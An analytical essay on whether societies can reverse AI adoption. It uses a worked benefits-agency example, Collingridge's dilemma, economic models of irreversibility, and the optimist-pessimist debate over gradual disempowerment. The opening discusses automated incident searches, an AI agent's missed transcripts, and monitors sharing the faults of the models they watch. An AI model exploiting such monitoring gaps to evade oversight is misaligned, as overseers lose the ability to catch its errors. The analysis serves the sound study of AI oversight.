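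Anthropic's search for incidents shows that this can work at a large scale. After finding the January case, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had done. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one a minute for 1,800 hours a year would have needed about 85 years to get through them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

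It also shows how an automated search can miss things. An AI agent carried out Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set that also had internet access, including the one from January. Anthropic discovered the gap only while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside review. The second search found the four known incidents again, which was a useful check. But all four came from tests built by the same partner, so the result is weaker evidence of how well Claude would recognise an unfamiliar kind of harm.

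A monitor may also share the faults of the system it watches. Suppose that an agency's software makes 1,000 errors a year and an independent monitor catches 900 of them. A second monitor, built on the same underlying model as the software, can't detect half of the errors and catches 90% of the rest, so it catches 450 and misses 550. The agency would see only the number caught, so if it used the second monitor, it could conclude that its software made half as many errors as it would with the first.

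Using a different model reduces this problem but leaves the agency dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run administration to become too complex for people to review properly, so any review may need more AI. If two systems disagree about a claim, the agency needs someone who can decide it without AI to tell which system is right. But it would need far fewer such people than a full reversal would require. Ten caseworkers who each rechecked five claims a day could cover about 1,000 a month, and they could test the monitor by planting errors for it to find.

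Forecasting could help with the missing comparison. Kulveit and colleagues suggest conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what will follow a decision and get their money back if nobody takes that decision. One market could estimate how many wrong refusals the agency would make next year if it kept its software, and another how many it would make if it went back to caseworkers. AI forecasters could trade in both. But the agency would probably go back only if something had already gone badly wrong. Traders in the second market would therefore expect a bad year even if they thought going back was a good idea, which would make reversal look worse than it is. Somebody would also have to measure wrong refusals to settle the bets.

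AI could also advise the people affected. Kulveit and colleagues propose "AI delegates" that would represent a person's interests and keep up with the AI systems that person has to deal with. A delegate could read a claimant's refusal letter, explain which rule the agency had misapplied and draft the appeal. If delegates led half of the 1,000 people wrongly refused each year to appeal, the agency would receive 500 valid complaints instead of 50, which would make the problem hard to miss. But if the delegate ran on the same model as the agency's software, it might tell those people they had no case.

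## Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

Even if monitors or AI delegates found the wrong refusals, they might find them only after most of the caseworkers had left. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought this was the usual pattern. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens next: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

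### Collingridge's dilemma

In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that change is difficult. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that people can't change one developed technology without changing many others.

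Slow adoption does not remove the dilemma, because entrenchment and knowledge of the harm both tend to grow with use. A slower pace may delay both.

Collingridge thought that predicting the effects of a new technology was hopeless, and recommended decisions that are easy to correct. With such a decision, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can soon put it right at small expense. Several properties help:

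| Property | Meaning | How a benefits agency might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Open options | Other ways of doing the job remain available | Caseworkers keep deciding some claims |
| Insensitivity to error | A wrong choice turns out little worse than the right one | The software may approve claims but not refuse them |
| Controllability | People can steer the technology in time and at reasonable cost | The agency can change the software's rules without waiting for the supplier |
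| Low control cost | The remedy for a mistake is cheap | The contract is short and trained staff can take over |
| Low fixed cost | Little money is lost if the choice proves wrong | The agency rents the software instead of building it |

Collingridge was especially wary of large projects such as nuclear power stations and the US space shuttle. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Software for deciding claims shows few of these signs, at least from the agency's side. It becomes entrenched mainly because caseworkers leave, and a buyer who checked only for Collingridge's signs would miss this.

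Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out that kind of prediction. If the agency kept 400 spare caseworkers for twenty years and the software never went wrong, it would have wasted a great deal of money. Croy also thinks a less flexible approach can be reasonable when a problem is urgent.

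Croy answers that with most technologies, people know something about the effects while there is still time to act. People could predict the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of the first cars. When little is known, Croy recommends developing several options and making sure that at least some are easy to correct. Automated benefit decisions are more like the electric car, since Robodebt and the cancelled systems in Michigan and Indiana have already shown how they can fail. The effects of a gradual loss of human influence over the economy and the state are harder to predict, as those of the car were in 1908.

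Genus and Stirling defend much of Collingridge's approach but find two other gaps. Collingridge preferred small steps, which are hard to reconcile with the fast and extensive change that problems such as climate change call for. He also did not explain how to identify the people a technology affects or give them real influence over it.

### Noticing, deciding and carrying out

The dilemma explains why knowledge tends to come late, but not whether it comes too late. For that we need to compare the delays with the window:

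$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{carry out}} < W$$

The first three terms are the times people take to recognise the harm, agree on a reversal and complete it. $W$ is the window, measured from the same starting date. Reversal corrects the harm only if the three delays add up to less than $W$.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefits agency has 1,000 caseworkers when it adopts the software and needs 400 to resume the old process. It trains no new ones, and a fixed share $r$ of those remaining leave each year. The window closes when only 400 are left:

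$$1000\,(1-r)^W = 400, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = \frac{\ln 0.4}{\ln(1-r)}$$

If 20% leave each year, the window is about 4.1 years. The agency takes two years to notice the wrong refusals, a year and a half to decide and a year to carry out the decision. That adds up to 4.5 years, so the agency is about five months too late. If only 10% leave each year, the window is about 8.7 years and the same agency has plenty of time. But if slower change also doubles every delay, the total is nine years and the reversal again comes too late.

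| Caseworkers leaving each year | Window | Total delay | Caseworkers left when the delays end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1 years | 4.5 years | 366 | Fails |
| 10% | 8.7 years | 4.5 years | 622 | Succeeds |
| 10%, with every delay doubled | 8.7 years | 9 years | 387 | Fails |

Slow adoption helps only if the delays grow by a smaller proportion than the window. If the agency was already going to be late, the delays must grow by noticeably less than the window does. Here the window slightly more than doubles, but the delays can grow by only 93% before the agency runs out of time.

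Slower adoption need not double every delay. Suppose that the agency needs to see a certain number of automated decisions before the pattern of refusals becomes clear, and that the software's share of claims rises steadily from zero. The total number of automated decisions then grows with the square of time. If the share rises half as fast, the agency needs about 1.4 times as long to collect the same evidence, so noticing would take 2.8 years instead of two. If the decision depends on elections and budgets, and the reversal depends on hiring, those delays might not change at all. The total would then be 5.3 years, well inside the longer window.

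Slower change can also more than double the delay before anyone responds, since an alarm that compares each year with the last may miss a gradual rise. A minister who would act at once on a scandal may put off a problem that gets slightly worse every year.

Slow adoption may lengthen the window less than optimists hope, because it does not slow retirement. If 12% of caseworkers would leave each year anyway and the agency trains no replacements, the window is at most about 7.2 years, however slowly the software spreads. The window starts to close when training stops, and managers who expect the software may stop training before it arrives.

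Small measures can matter a lot when the agency is only slightly too late. If it cut yearly departures from 20% to 18% by persuading some staff to stay, the window would be 4.6 years and the reversal would succeed. It would also succeed if staff stopped leaving as soon as the agency announced its decision, because only the first 3.5 years would then count against the window. An agency that still missed the window would lack only 34 of the 400 caseworkers. It could train 34 more, but claimants would wait longer and the reversal would cost more.

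A reversal may depend on several conditions, and the time available for it ends when the first of them lapses. The agency might have enough caseworkers for nine years but lose the right to leave its contract after three. A bank might keep its lending officers but after two years be unable to afford to go back unless its rival did too.

### How the chances multiply

So far the only question has been how long each stage takes, but any of them may also fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people recognise the harm. If they do, there is a 50% chance that those in charge agree to a reversal. If they agree, there is an 80% chance that the agency can afford it, and if it can, a 95% chance that the old process works again. The chance of getting through all four is:

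$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.19$$

An engineer asked whether the agency could go back might say 95%, meaning that the old process would probably work if everything else were in place. A critic might say 19%, meaning that a harmful system would probably stay. The two may still agree on all four numbers. An adviser who already knows about the harm and wonders whether the agency will go back should say 38%.

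The product also helps show where effort would do the most good. If the engineers made the old process certain to work, the overall chance would rise only from 19% to 20%. But if the agency raised the chance of recognising the harm from 50% to 80%, perhaps by giving caseworkers a random sample of claims, the overall chance would rise to about 30%.

Each number has to be the chance given that the earlier stages have succeeded, or the product can be badly wrong. Suppose that half of all possible faults are glaring, with a 90% chance that people notice them and a 90% chance that ministers would act on them. The other half are subtle, and both chances are 10%. The chance that a fault passes both stages is then 41%, because the faults that people notice are mostly the ones ministers would act on. Multiplying the average chance for each stage, 50%, would give only 25%. The 41% is itself an average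 of 81% for glaring faults and 1% for subtle ones.

A longer window also allows the repeated attempts that optimists expect. When 10% of caseworkers leave each year and the delays stay at their original lengths, ministers who refuse a reversal the first time can consider it twice more before the window closes. If each of the three decisions has an independent 50% chance of approving the reversal, the chance of at least one approval is 87.5%, and the overall chance rises from 19% to about 33%. When 20% leave each year, there isn't time for even one attempt. The extra attempts are an advantage of slow change, but they don't help with a harm that nobody recognises.

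### What waiting is worth

If the agency might be unable to go back later, it could wait before adopting. In 1974, economists showed how to value such a delay. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. They found that even decision-makers who do not mind risk will choose irreversible development too often if they replace an uncertain future with its average and ignore what they may learn.

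An invented example with a forest shows why. Clearing it for farmland would bring 60 this decade and 60 in the next. Keeping it would bring 20 this decade. In the next decade, the forest will turn out to be worth either 160 or 20, with equal chances. The higher value might come from someone finding a valuable plant there.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 60 + 60 = 120 |
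| Promise now to keep it for both decades | 20 + 90 = 110 |
| Keep it this decade, then decide | 20 + ½ × 160 + ½ × 60 = 130 |

Waiting is worth 10 more than clearing, because the owner can keep the forest if it proves valuable and still clear it if it does not. Someone who compared only the first two choices would miss this and clear the forest. The extra 10 is the option value of waiting, the older idea behind Li's case for delay. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, waiting has this extra value only if it brings new information. If the owner would know no more in ten years than today, waiting would just postpone the farming.

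The gain from keeping options open can be small compared with other considerations. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that option value justified more conservation, but that the ordinary difficulties of valuing a forest mattered considerably more. The OECD also notes that both options can be irreversible. A government that delays action on climate change avoids unrecoverable spending but allows permanent warming. Likewise, a government that delays medical AI keeps its doctors in practice, but some patients may die whom the technology would have saved.

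Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, extend the argument from two periods to three. They define a critical period as one in which people must act because they expect that, if they wait, acting later will never be worthwhile. Such a period resembles the last moment of a window for reversal. They also point out that the irreversibility that matters is economic. A steel mill beside a lake could physically become a bowling alley, but the owner may never have a reason to convert it.

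Their results for delayed harm partly support the optimists. If an action becomes irreversible only after a lag, the prospect of learning does not always favour caution at the start, since people can use what they learn during the lag. When the benefits agency buys its first form-reading software, it loses very few options. The argument for waiting is much stronger when the agency is about to close its training course or let its remaining experts go.

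### If time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use similar reasoning to work out how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as AI. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may one day cause a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Some sectors can then switch back, but others cannot.

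People in the model learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If $\mu$ is the current belief that a disaster will ever come and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

In their example, $\mu$ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. If none has occurred, $\mu$ falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

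A planner who cares about the whole of society should let a sector adopt when the immediate gain is greater than the expected loss. For a sector that the new technology suits as well as the old one, the condition is:

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta - 1)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

$Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the gain from switching. On the right, $\mu\lambda$ is the chance per year of a disaster, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket contains what a stuck sector would lose from then on. The first part is the output of the old technology, and the second is the damage, which is $\delta$ times the new output, minus the new output itself. The growth rates are $g_O$ and $g_N$, and $\rho$ is the planner's discount rate.

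Acemoglu and Lensman set $\eta$ at one half and let damage range from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years and start very slowly. With these values, the condition allows only about 3% of sectors to adopt in the first 20 years, but more than three-quarters by year 40.

If the new technology grows faster, at 3.8%, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years. With a discount rate of 4%, the divisor $\rho - g_N$ falls from 1.4% to 0.2%, so lasting damage counts about seven times as heavily. The technology's benefits also last into the distant future, so a few years of delay matter less. The result depends on large damage, because faster growth is a reason for faster adoption when damage is smaller than the new technology's output.

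This supports going slowly, but not quite for the optimists' reason. In the model, gradual adoption helps because fewer sectors are exposed when a disaster is recognised, not because any sector has more time to notice it and go back. Everyone recognises the disaster at once, and every sector that can switch back does so immediately. A sector that adopted last month is also as likely to be stuck as one that adopted 30 years ago.

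The order in which sectors adopt AI also matters. The planner should hold back the sectors that could do the most harm, but firms decide based on their own profits. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms. Firms that bear only part of the damage also adopt too early. Taxes could slow them down, or a regulator could bar the most dangerous sectors from adopting until the risk looked low enough. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that organisations have been slowest to adopt AI where decisions have serious consequences. If that continues, sectors would adopt AI in roughly the recommended order without much regulation.

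Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions because nobody knows the true parameter values. They also accept that early use might help people learn about misuse, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. Fisher and Hanemann had similarly written in a footnote that the case for waiting may weaken if acting produces information that waiting does not.

### If only use reveals the harm

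Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models AI adoption over two periods. Each unit of AI use brings a benefit $b$, but there is a probability $\mu$ that it also does damage $d$, which is greater than $b$. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out by the end of the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner is certain to discover the harm under full adoption and learns nothing if there is no adoption.

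Suppose first that adoption is reversible. A planner who adopts AI everywhere gets $b - \mu d$ on average in the first period. In the second, the planner keeps AI if it has proved harmless and otherwise gives it up. With $\beta$ for the weight given to the second period, full adoption is worthwhile when:

$$(b - \mu d) + \beta(1-\mu)\,b > 0$$

Let $b$ be 1, $d$ be 3 and $\beta$ be 0.9. If the planner can't learn whether AI is harmful, it should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 33%. If the planner can learn this by using AI, full adoption is worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches about 49%. A planner who thinks AI is 45% likely to be harmful should therefore adopt it to find out, despite an expected loss in the first period.

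If adoption is irreversible, any part of the economy that adopts AI must keep it, even if it proves harmful. The planner then has a reason to adopt AI in only part of the economy, to learn from it without exposing the whole economy to harm. With the same figures, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 30% should start with about 59% of the economy, but would adopt everywhere if there were nothing to learn. A planner who puts it at 35% should start with about 46%, but would adopt nowhere if there were nothing to learn. These shares are calculated from the model's payoffs, since the solutions printed in the January 2024 manuscript contain algebraic errors that change the exact numbers but not the pattern.

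Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which people find out about harm without using AI in the real world. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that knowledge comes with time is of this kind. The table shows how the prospect of learning should change adoption in the first period:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning requires use** | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if AI looks worthwhile so far; faster if it looks somewhat too risky |
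| **Learning happens without use** | No change | Adopt more slowly if AI looks worthwhile so far; otherwise no change |

A laboratory test can show that a model misreads medical reports, but it can't easily show what happens when a million people change their behaviour in response to the model. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in a short test but has wider effects once everyone uses it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the argument for general readers, concludes that unless people are very worried, a pause makes sense only if they can learn about the harms during it.

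In the model, full adoption reveals every harm by the end of the first period. This is optimistic, since researchers still dispute the effects of social media. The model also has a single planner, whereas Gans points out that real governments can learn from each other's experience. Each may therefore prefer to let others go first, and the world may then learn too little. Gans leaves out the concentration of power, and doubts that learning about the technology would do much to guide policy on that problem. The model therefore has little bearing on the main fear of Kulveit and colleagues.

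Reversibility depends partly on how quickly people act, though Gans treats it as a fixed property of the technology. If the benefits agency needs 4.5 years to notice a fault, decide and go back, and its window for doing so is 8.7 years, it can treat adoption as reversible and may have good reason to learn by using the software widely. If the window is 4.1 years, adoption is irreversible in practice, even though each step could be undone in the first year. Faster adoption might reveal the fault sooner, but it could also shorten the window by driving caseworkers out sooner. It helps only if it reduces the time the agency needs by more than it reduces the window.

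### Starting with a few offices

An agency can often learn from using an AI system without exposing all its staff to it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between releasing a system immediately and trying it under controlled conditions. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

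Suppose the agency's 1,000 caseworkers are spread evenly over ten offices, each of which handles 10,000 valid claims a year. Detecting a rise in wrong refusals from 5% to 5.9% takes roughly 10,000 valid claims from each period. Ten offices using the software would handle that many in about five weeks, and two would take six months. With only two offices using it, the agency would detect the rise about five months later, but 800 caseworkers would still be deciding claims, twice as many as it needs to go back to working without the software.

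The trial has to be long enough for slow harms to appear, and some would not appear at all. A trial in two offices cannot show what happens when every landlord and neighbouring agency relies on instant decisions, or when nobody trains caseworkers any more. Staff in the other eight offices may also start looking for new jobs once they expect the software to arrive. The agency would need to keep hiring and training caseworkers throughout, even if the trial looked likely to succeed.

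## Where optimists and pessimists mean different things

An optimist and a pessimist could accept every figure from the agency's trial and still disagree about whether its use of AI is reversible. Both could be right, because the optimist may mean that the agency could return to caseworkers next year, while the pessimist may mean that a country where every agency, bank and hospital had bought similar software would never give it up.

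### Eight claims and what each one needs

The table sorts eight claims by the kind of reversibility they depend on and by level, from a single product to the whole world. One comes from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* endorses the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and thinks it is even stronger than they make it.

| Claim | Source | Kind | Level | Left unsaid |
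|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot that steals would face "immediate shutdown and redesign" | Narayanan and Kapoor | Technical reversibility | Product | Who does the work once people depend on the machine |
| The risks of loose supervision are "a natural check against ceding too much control" | Narayanan and Kapoor | Cost of reversal | Firm | What happens if the AI serves the firm well and harms somebody else |
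| Once companies have to pay for poor safety, "the race goes away" | Narayanan and Kapoor | Coordinated reversal | State | Whether the industry can block the law |
| Releasing AI in steps will "give society time to adapt to changes" | OpenAI | Recognition, political feasibility | World | Whether the window stays open for as long as adapting takes |
| Slowing down can "buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts" | Kapoor and colleagues | Recognition, political feasibility | State | How much of that time passes before anyone sees a problem |
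| Those who resist pressure to use AI "will eventually be displaced by those who do not" | Kulveit and colleagues | Unilateral reversal | Firm, state | Whether they could resist together |
| Rulers could alter a locked-in society, but "it's just that they won't" | MacAskill, for Forethought | Political feasibility | State, world | What might persuade or replace them |
| Humanity may have no way out "that it is plausibly willing to take" | Mowshowitz | Political feasibility, coordinated reversal | World | What might change its willingness |

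Some of these claims only seem to conflict. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulation ends a race, they have in mind fire safety in American garment factories, hygiene in meatpacking, and accidents on steamboats, in mines and in early aviation. Kulveit and colleagues describe what happens to someone who holds back alone. A meatpacker who paid for clean premises in 1900 might have lost business to dirtier rivals, but could have stayed clean at little disadvantage once inspectors visited everyone. Both claims could be true, because Narayanan and Kapoor's is about coordinated reversal and Kulveit and colleagues' is about unilateral reversal.

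In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make the pessimists' argument about one important case, a rule that a person must approve everything an AI system does. They expect that in most settings this person would approve actions without properly checking them, or the firm would lose to a less safe competitor. They therefore prefer cheaper controls, such as audits, live monitoring and automatic cut-outs. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken strict oversight in general. Both sides thus agree that competition discourages expensive supervision, but they disagree about whether cheaper supervision is good enough.

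"Irreversible" also has a strong sense, in which nobody could undo the change, and a weaker one. MacAskill deliberately uses the weaker sense because the strong one would leave out the most worrying cases, in which powerful people could change a society but keep choosing not to. Lock-in in this weaker sense need not be bad. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have made some liberal values last for an extremely long time by writing them into the constitution. Americans could have amended it at any point in the past two centuries, but the values lasted because enough people kept them.

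Mowshowitz's "point of no return" is weak in the same way, since it depends on what people are willing to do, and that can change quickly. In early 2020, governments closed schools and borders, which hardly any voter would have accepted a few weeks earlier. A pessimist who means "won't" therefore needs to explain why people will not change their minds. MacAskill's explanation is that rulers could build AI-enforced institutions, which would turn "won't" into something close to "can't".

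### From one system to a whole society

OpenAI's post on safety makes claims about both individual systems and society as a whole. It says people must be able to "intervene and deactivate capabilities", even in systems that can copy themselves. It also says gradual release gives society time to adapt. It is easy to confuse the two claims and assume that if people can switch off each system, society can change course.

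An invented example shows the mistake. Suppose 1,000 hospitals let AI read their scans, and each would need to hire ten radiologists to stop using it. Outside these hospitals, 3,000 radiologists still practise. Any one hospital, or any 300, could hire enough of them within months, but all 1,000 together would need 10,000. Every hospital manager could truthfully say that the hospital can do without AI, but a health minister would be badly wrong to conclude from their answers, or from testing hospitals one at a time, that all the hospitals could do without it at once.

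Similarly, the market may punish a firm for its mistakes without reversing the harm to society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to play a large part in keeping people in control of AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, objects that a developer in a race may accept errors in return for speed. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a case where the market would act too late. If one company's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. The company would later go out of business, but that would be little comfort. They regard such concentrated power as a bigger problem than AI accidents.

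They mostly avoid the slip, because they argue separately about products, firms and states. They also do not assume that AI is safe just because adoption is slow. A later post in their newsletter, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, separates two arguments that readers of the original essay had treated as one. The argument about jobs relies on slow adoption, because firms need years to build products and reorganise work. The argument about misuse does not, because criminals can use AI without waiting for companies to reorganise. It relies on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

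The slip is easier to make in shorter statements, such as the one in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition gives institutions time to understand what is happening. It does give them time, but the statement leaves open whether they will still be able to act on what they learn. The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor makes the related point that a slow change can still be unprecedented, because the pace of adoption reflects how institutions behave and reveals little about how different the world will be once they have finished adopting AI.

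### From one firm to every firm

Pessimists make the opposite mistake. They argue that because no firm can stop alone without losing business, AI adoption cannot be stopped. A shop that closes on Sundays may lose customers to one that opens, but German law closes most shops on Sundays, and this has not put German shopkeepers out of business. If firms cannot stop alone, somebody has to organise them to stop together, and whether anyone can do that is a separate question.

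Kulveit and colleagues treat whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it as a separate question. They answer "Not necessarily", because of the feedback between money and politics. They also warn that limits on AI will work much less well if only some countries adopt them, since the strongest economies could then be the ones whose people have lost the most influence. That warning is still about acting alone, but it concerns countries rather than firms.

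Mowshowitz argues that anyone who doubts the world could agree to stop developing more capable AI should doubt even more that it could agree to stop using AI. His reason is that nearly every firm, official and household could gain by using AI, so a ban on use would need far more intrusive rules than a ban on further development.

This comparison is sound, but it assumes that people would need to stop most uses of AI. A pessimist who mainly wanted human judgement in courts, armies, tax offices and benefits agencies would need to persuade governments, which already run those institutions. That is a much smaller task than persuading every shopkeeper. Persuading governments might not be enough, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to begin in the economy and spread to the state. But a pessimist should still say which uses have to end before concluding that nobody can end them.

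### Both arguments with the kinds named

With each kind of reversibility written in, the optimists' argument looks like this:

1. Organisations take decades to adopt AI for important decisions.
2. While a use is new, an organisation can stop it and return the work to people. (Technical reversibility, product)
3. Faulty AI costs a firm more than it saves, so the firm repairs or abandons it. (Cost of reversal, firm)
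4. If the harm falls on others, people trace it to the AI. (Recognition, state)
5. Lawmakers act, even if the industry objects. (Political feasibility, state)
6. The new rules bind every rival, so none loses by obeying. (Coordinated reversal, state)
7. Society can therefore change course.

The second step holds well for recent adoption, and the third holds when the firm or its customers feel the damage. The fourth holds for harms like car crashes, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it may fail for harms like those of social media. A long history of safety regulation supports the sixth, at least where inspectors can see what they are regulating.

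The fifth step is the weakest, as the optimists know. The post about government intervention partly attributes the US federal government's failure to invest in resilience to "sclerosis". It presents policymakers with a choice between improving ordinary policymaking now and resorting later to harsher, less effective measures. If they do neither, the argument stops at step four, and the harm continues even though everyone is aware of it.

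The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. A country can correct the uses of AI whose harms people can see and trace, provided its politicians act while it still has the means to reverse them. This would include many defective products and bad purchases. The conclusion can't be extended to the whole world, because no step in the argument connects one country to all countries.

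The pessimists' argument also changes when each kind has a name:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people in one role after another.
2. A firm or state that keeps people in those roles falls behind. (Unilateral reversal)
3. Rivals could agree to keep people, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. (Coordinated reversal)
4. As institutions need people less, those who want an agreement have less power to obtain it. (Political feasibility)
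5. Services meanwhile improve, so few people see what they are losing. (Recognition)
6. The ability to do the work without AI fades and becomes expensive to rebuild. (Technical reversibility, cost of reversal)
7. People therefore lose their influence for good.

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the first step. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but expect people to move into specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to minding machines. The second step holds where rivals compete for the same customers, but applies much less well to a court or a school. The third describes a difficulty that governments have sometimes overcome. Most of the argument depends on the fourth, which nobody has yet measured. The sixth gives good reason to expect that going back will be slow and costly, but that isn't enough to establish the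 conclusion.

The fourth and fifth steps are alternatives, though they can look inconsistent at first because people who are happy with their services don't need the power to change them. Adoption continues if people don't object, and it also continues if they object but nobody has to listen. This gives the pessimists an advantage in argument, because the optimists' case fails if any step between harm and remedy fails.

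The steps support the conclusion that reversal becomes less likely the longer people wait, but they don't show that it is ruled out "for good". A barrier that stops a reversal this decade may come down in the next, after a scandal, an election or a fall in costs. To show that reversal will never happen, a pessimist would also have to show that at least one barrier will always remain.

### Changing course without going back

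The optimists' best reply is that society seldom needs to go back. Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea of resilience from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who compare four ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution try to deal with harm before anyone uses the technology. Liability and resilience deal with it afterwards, though resilience also requires preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two are poorly suited to AI because its risks are hard to determine in advance. Liability is more useful, but victims may be unable to prove what caused their injury, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful inventions.

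The corrections that Narayanan and Kapoor propose leave AI in use, and so do those that OpenAI lists. Narayanan and Kapoor want a resilient society that aims for a "soft landing" after a shock, supported by early warning systems, compulsory reports of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers, and support for the free press and fair labour markets. OpenAI lists three options for a model that turns out to be too dangerous for general release: running it in a restricted environment, offering it only to trusted users, or releasing tools the model has developed while keeping the model itself private.

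Kapoor and colleagues go further and criticise people who want to preserve existing arrangements for their own sake. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced their new research organisation, STABL, charts how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it down. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously, as do some of their strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the growth of capabilities. Defenders of the status quo take only the bottlenecks seriously and use them to keep AI out. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among the few who take both seriously.

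Some optimists think going back can itself be a mistake. They mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. If AI halved the number of missed tumours and a hospital's staff then forgot how to read scans without it, these optimists would probably ask first whether patients were better off. They could look back on thirty years without a single reversal and not consider that a failure.

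The chart is less helpful for sorting views about reversibility, because neither axis measures whether people can correct a change once it has happened. Kulveit and colleagues arguably belong in the same corner as Kapoor and colleagues, since they expect AI to transform society and devote most of their paper to institutions, but the two groups disagree about where institutions will lead.

Wanting to remove bottlenecks also conflicts with relying on them for time to correct mistakes. In medicine, Kapoor and colleagues note, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether trials could be faster. Faster trials could bring great benefits, but they would also bring adoption forward. They would leave as much room for correction as before only if regulators got quicker at finding and withdrawing bad drugs, as well as at approving new ones.

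The pessimists' best reply is that adapting forward takes much the same abilities as going back, because both require somebody to notice the harm and somebody with power to care. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment may "subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction", which would prevent both adapting and going back. They argue that states and economies have needed people, even while doing terrible things under human control. This need gave people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. Mowshowitz puts less weight than they do on a government's need for taxpayers, and more on people's ability to rebel, strike or not turn up for work.

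Narayanan and Kapoor, who are on the optimists' side, quote a definition of resilience that supports the pessimists' concern. Under that definition, a resilient system keeps "essentially the same function, structure, feedbacks, and therefore identity". Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will go on functioning after they have stopped depending on people. For example, a benefits agency might pay every claim correctly and on time, although no claimant, voter or minister could any longer make it change a rule. The agency would have kept its function but lost its feedbacks, so it would not be resilient under the definition the optimists quote.

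Resilience therefore addresses the pessimists' concern only if it includes protecting the ways people correct their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor include this, since they want to protect the foundations of democracy whatever happens with AI. Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative democratic processes, and institutions that would hold up even if the economy no longer needed human work. On this point the two sides recommend similar policies for different reasons.

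### Concessions on both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that very rapid adoption could happen too fast for regulators to keep up, and that slow regulation is a problem even at today's pace. Some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could backfire if AI became superintelligent, so they recommend pursuing these cautiously while improving governments' "readiness to change course". But governments that changed course on open models couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

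OpenAI has conceded that releasing models step by step is not enough by itself. In *Built for broad benefit*, it says it wants the world to be able to coordinate, including to slow frontier development when safety work needs to catch up. It also expects that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Governments and companies have little more than a year to prepare if slowing down is to be an option by then.

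On the other side, Kulveit and colleagues believe it is "currently possible to intervene" and say researchers still have to find out where any tipping points lie. They propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue that would partly pay for keeping people in key sectors. Such a subsidy would directly lower the cost of reversal. All three measures depend on governments that answer to people and can enforce their laws, so anyone who proposes them believes there is still time to act.

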